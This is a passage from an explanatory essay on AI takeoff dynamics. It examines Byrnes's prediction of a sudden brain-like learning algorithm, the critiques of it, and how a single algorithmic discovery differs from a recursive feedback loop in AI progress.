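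A commenter on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* says the difference would matter where good training data runs out. As long as that data is plentiful and learning from experience takes more resources, companies will keep using the data and won't need Sutskever's learner. This seems right for jobs that many people have already documented, but AI research depends on questions that nobody has answered yet.

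### An undiscovered brain-like algorithm

In 2025 Byrnes combined these ideas into a much more alarming prediction. He thinks language models will never be able to do some things that people can, such as founding a company and building it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue without help. He expects somebody to find a different learning algorithm that can, probably within 5 to 25 years, and he expects the change to be sudden. His argument runs roughly as follows:

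1. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units that run more or less the same learning algorithm and start out nearly random.
2. The design has to fit in the genome, and it changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, so it can't be very complicated.
3. The same design let people invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which played any part in its evolution.
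4. Nobody knows how it works, so a simple and extremely powerful L is still waiting for somebody to find it.

He guesses that this algorithm could train a human-level AI from scratch on about one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022. If so, a small group could build such an AI with little warning, and limits on large data centres wouldn't stop them.

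The computing claim is the easiest to question. Storing one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion connections would fill more than 3,000 graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. A card that does 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 95 years to do the 3 × 10^23 operations in the earlier guess. Byrnes therefore assumes that the useful part of the brain's work is far smaller. But his scenario doesn't entirely depend on that assumption. One reader put the cost of 3 × 10^23 operations at about $200,000 in 2025 and expected it to fall within five years to about $30,000, which many research groups could afford.

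Other critics doubt that the cortex holds what language models lack. One, who has worked on models of the brain, thinks the cortex predicts its inputs much as a transformer does, and that language models mainly lack counterparts to the regions beneath the cortex. On this view, AGI would be a language model with additions rather than a new kind of system. Others point out that the brain looks messy rather than simple. They add that several alternatives to the Transformer have matched it without clearly beating it, which suggests that large gains from new designs are rare. Byrnes's supporters can answer that these alternatives take the same general approach as the Transformer and so may have the same limits.

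One objection is that somebody would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. Byrnes replies that people overlooked wheels on suitcases for a long time, and that a short proof can still take a century to find. But a learning algorithm that needs very little computation should show its advantage in small experiments, which thousands of researchers can run. The Transformer gives little support to his scenario. Gundlach and colleagues found that its advantage over the LSTM was modest in small runs and became enormous only as companies spent more on computation.

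Byrnes told Liron that he had been wrong to say language models would "plateau", because they keep improving in many ways, and that he would probably have been surprised by what they can do now. He still expects them to struggle with work that is unlike anything in their training data. If they can eventually learn to do such work, his brain-like algorithm may still exist, but AI would already be very capable by the time it arrived.

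### One discovery or a feedback loop

Neither Byrnes's scenario nor Soares's requires recursive self-improvement. Soares points out that people left other animals behind without understanding or controlling their own minds well enough to redesign them. Human researchers could discover a much better L, as they discovered the Transformer, and a training run would then produce the jump. The commenter on Pope's essay likewise argues that when an AI in a story takes off because it starts to learn by itself, the speed comes from assuming a sudden large improvement in the algorithm.

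A single discovery can make training much more efficient at once without speeding up later progress, whereas feedback keeps increasing the pace. Suppose that training efficiency has been doubling every six months, and somebody finds a method that is 1,000 times as efficient. That is about ten doublings, or five years of progress, at once, but the next doubling still takes six months. Now suppose there is no such discovery, and feedback makes each doubling take 7% less time than the one before, as in the earlier example. Ten doublings then take about three years and nine months, and the eleventh takes only three months.

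The two possibilities also need different evidence. Steeply diminishing returns in AI research would count against an explosion through feedback, but they wouldn't show that nobody will find a brain-like algorithm. A child's ability to learn from few words may show that a better L exists, but it isn't evidence about whether AI can accelerate its own improvement. Measures such as the share of research that Claude leads might give some warning of a strong feedback loop, but not of a discovery by a small team working without much help from AI.

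It can be hard to tell from the record alone which of the two has happened. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky describes how farming led to surpluses and cities, which let some people spend their lives on a single subject. Human history sped up enormously as one change led to another. He points out that this kind of cascade can look like a sudden break even when the pressure behind it is steady.

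Pope rejects the evolutionary argument but still thinks feedback could make AI progress very fast. AI systems might contribute more to AI research than people do, or they might collect their own training data, for example by running biology experiments much faster than human scientists can. He expects both to be less abrupt than the start of human culture, because neither would suddenly start a process many times faster than anything before it. He also thinks people could study the risks of both in current systems.

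Discovering a much better learning algorithm could also start or strengthen a feedback loop, since the algorithm could learn to do AI research. Byrnes expects language models to help find it only as useful tools, much as existing software does. If a language model found it mostly by itself, the discovery would be an unusually productive cycle of a loop that was already running. The speed of later progress would depend partly on how long the new algorithm took to train. If Byrnes is right that it needs only a few chips, and if a training run takes days rather than months, each later cycle could be much shorter than it is now.
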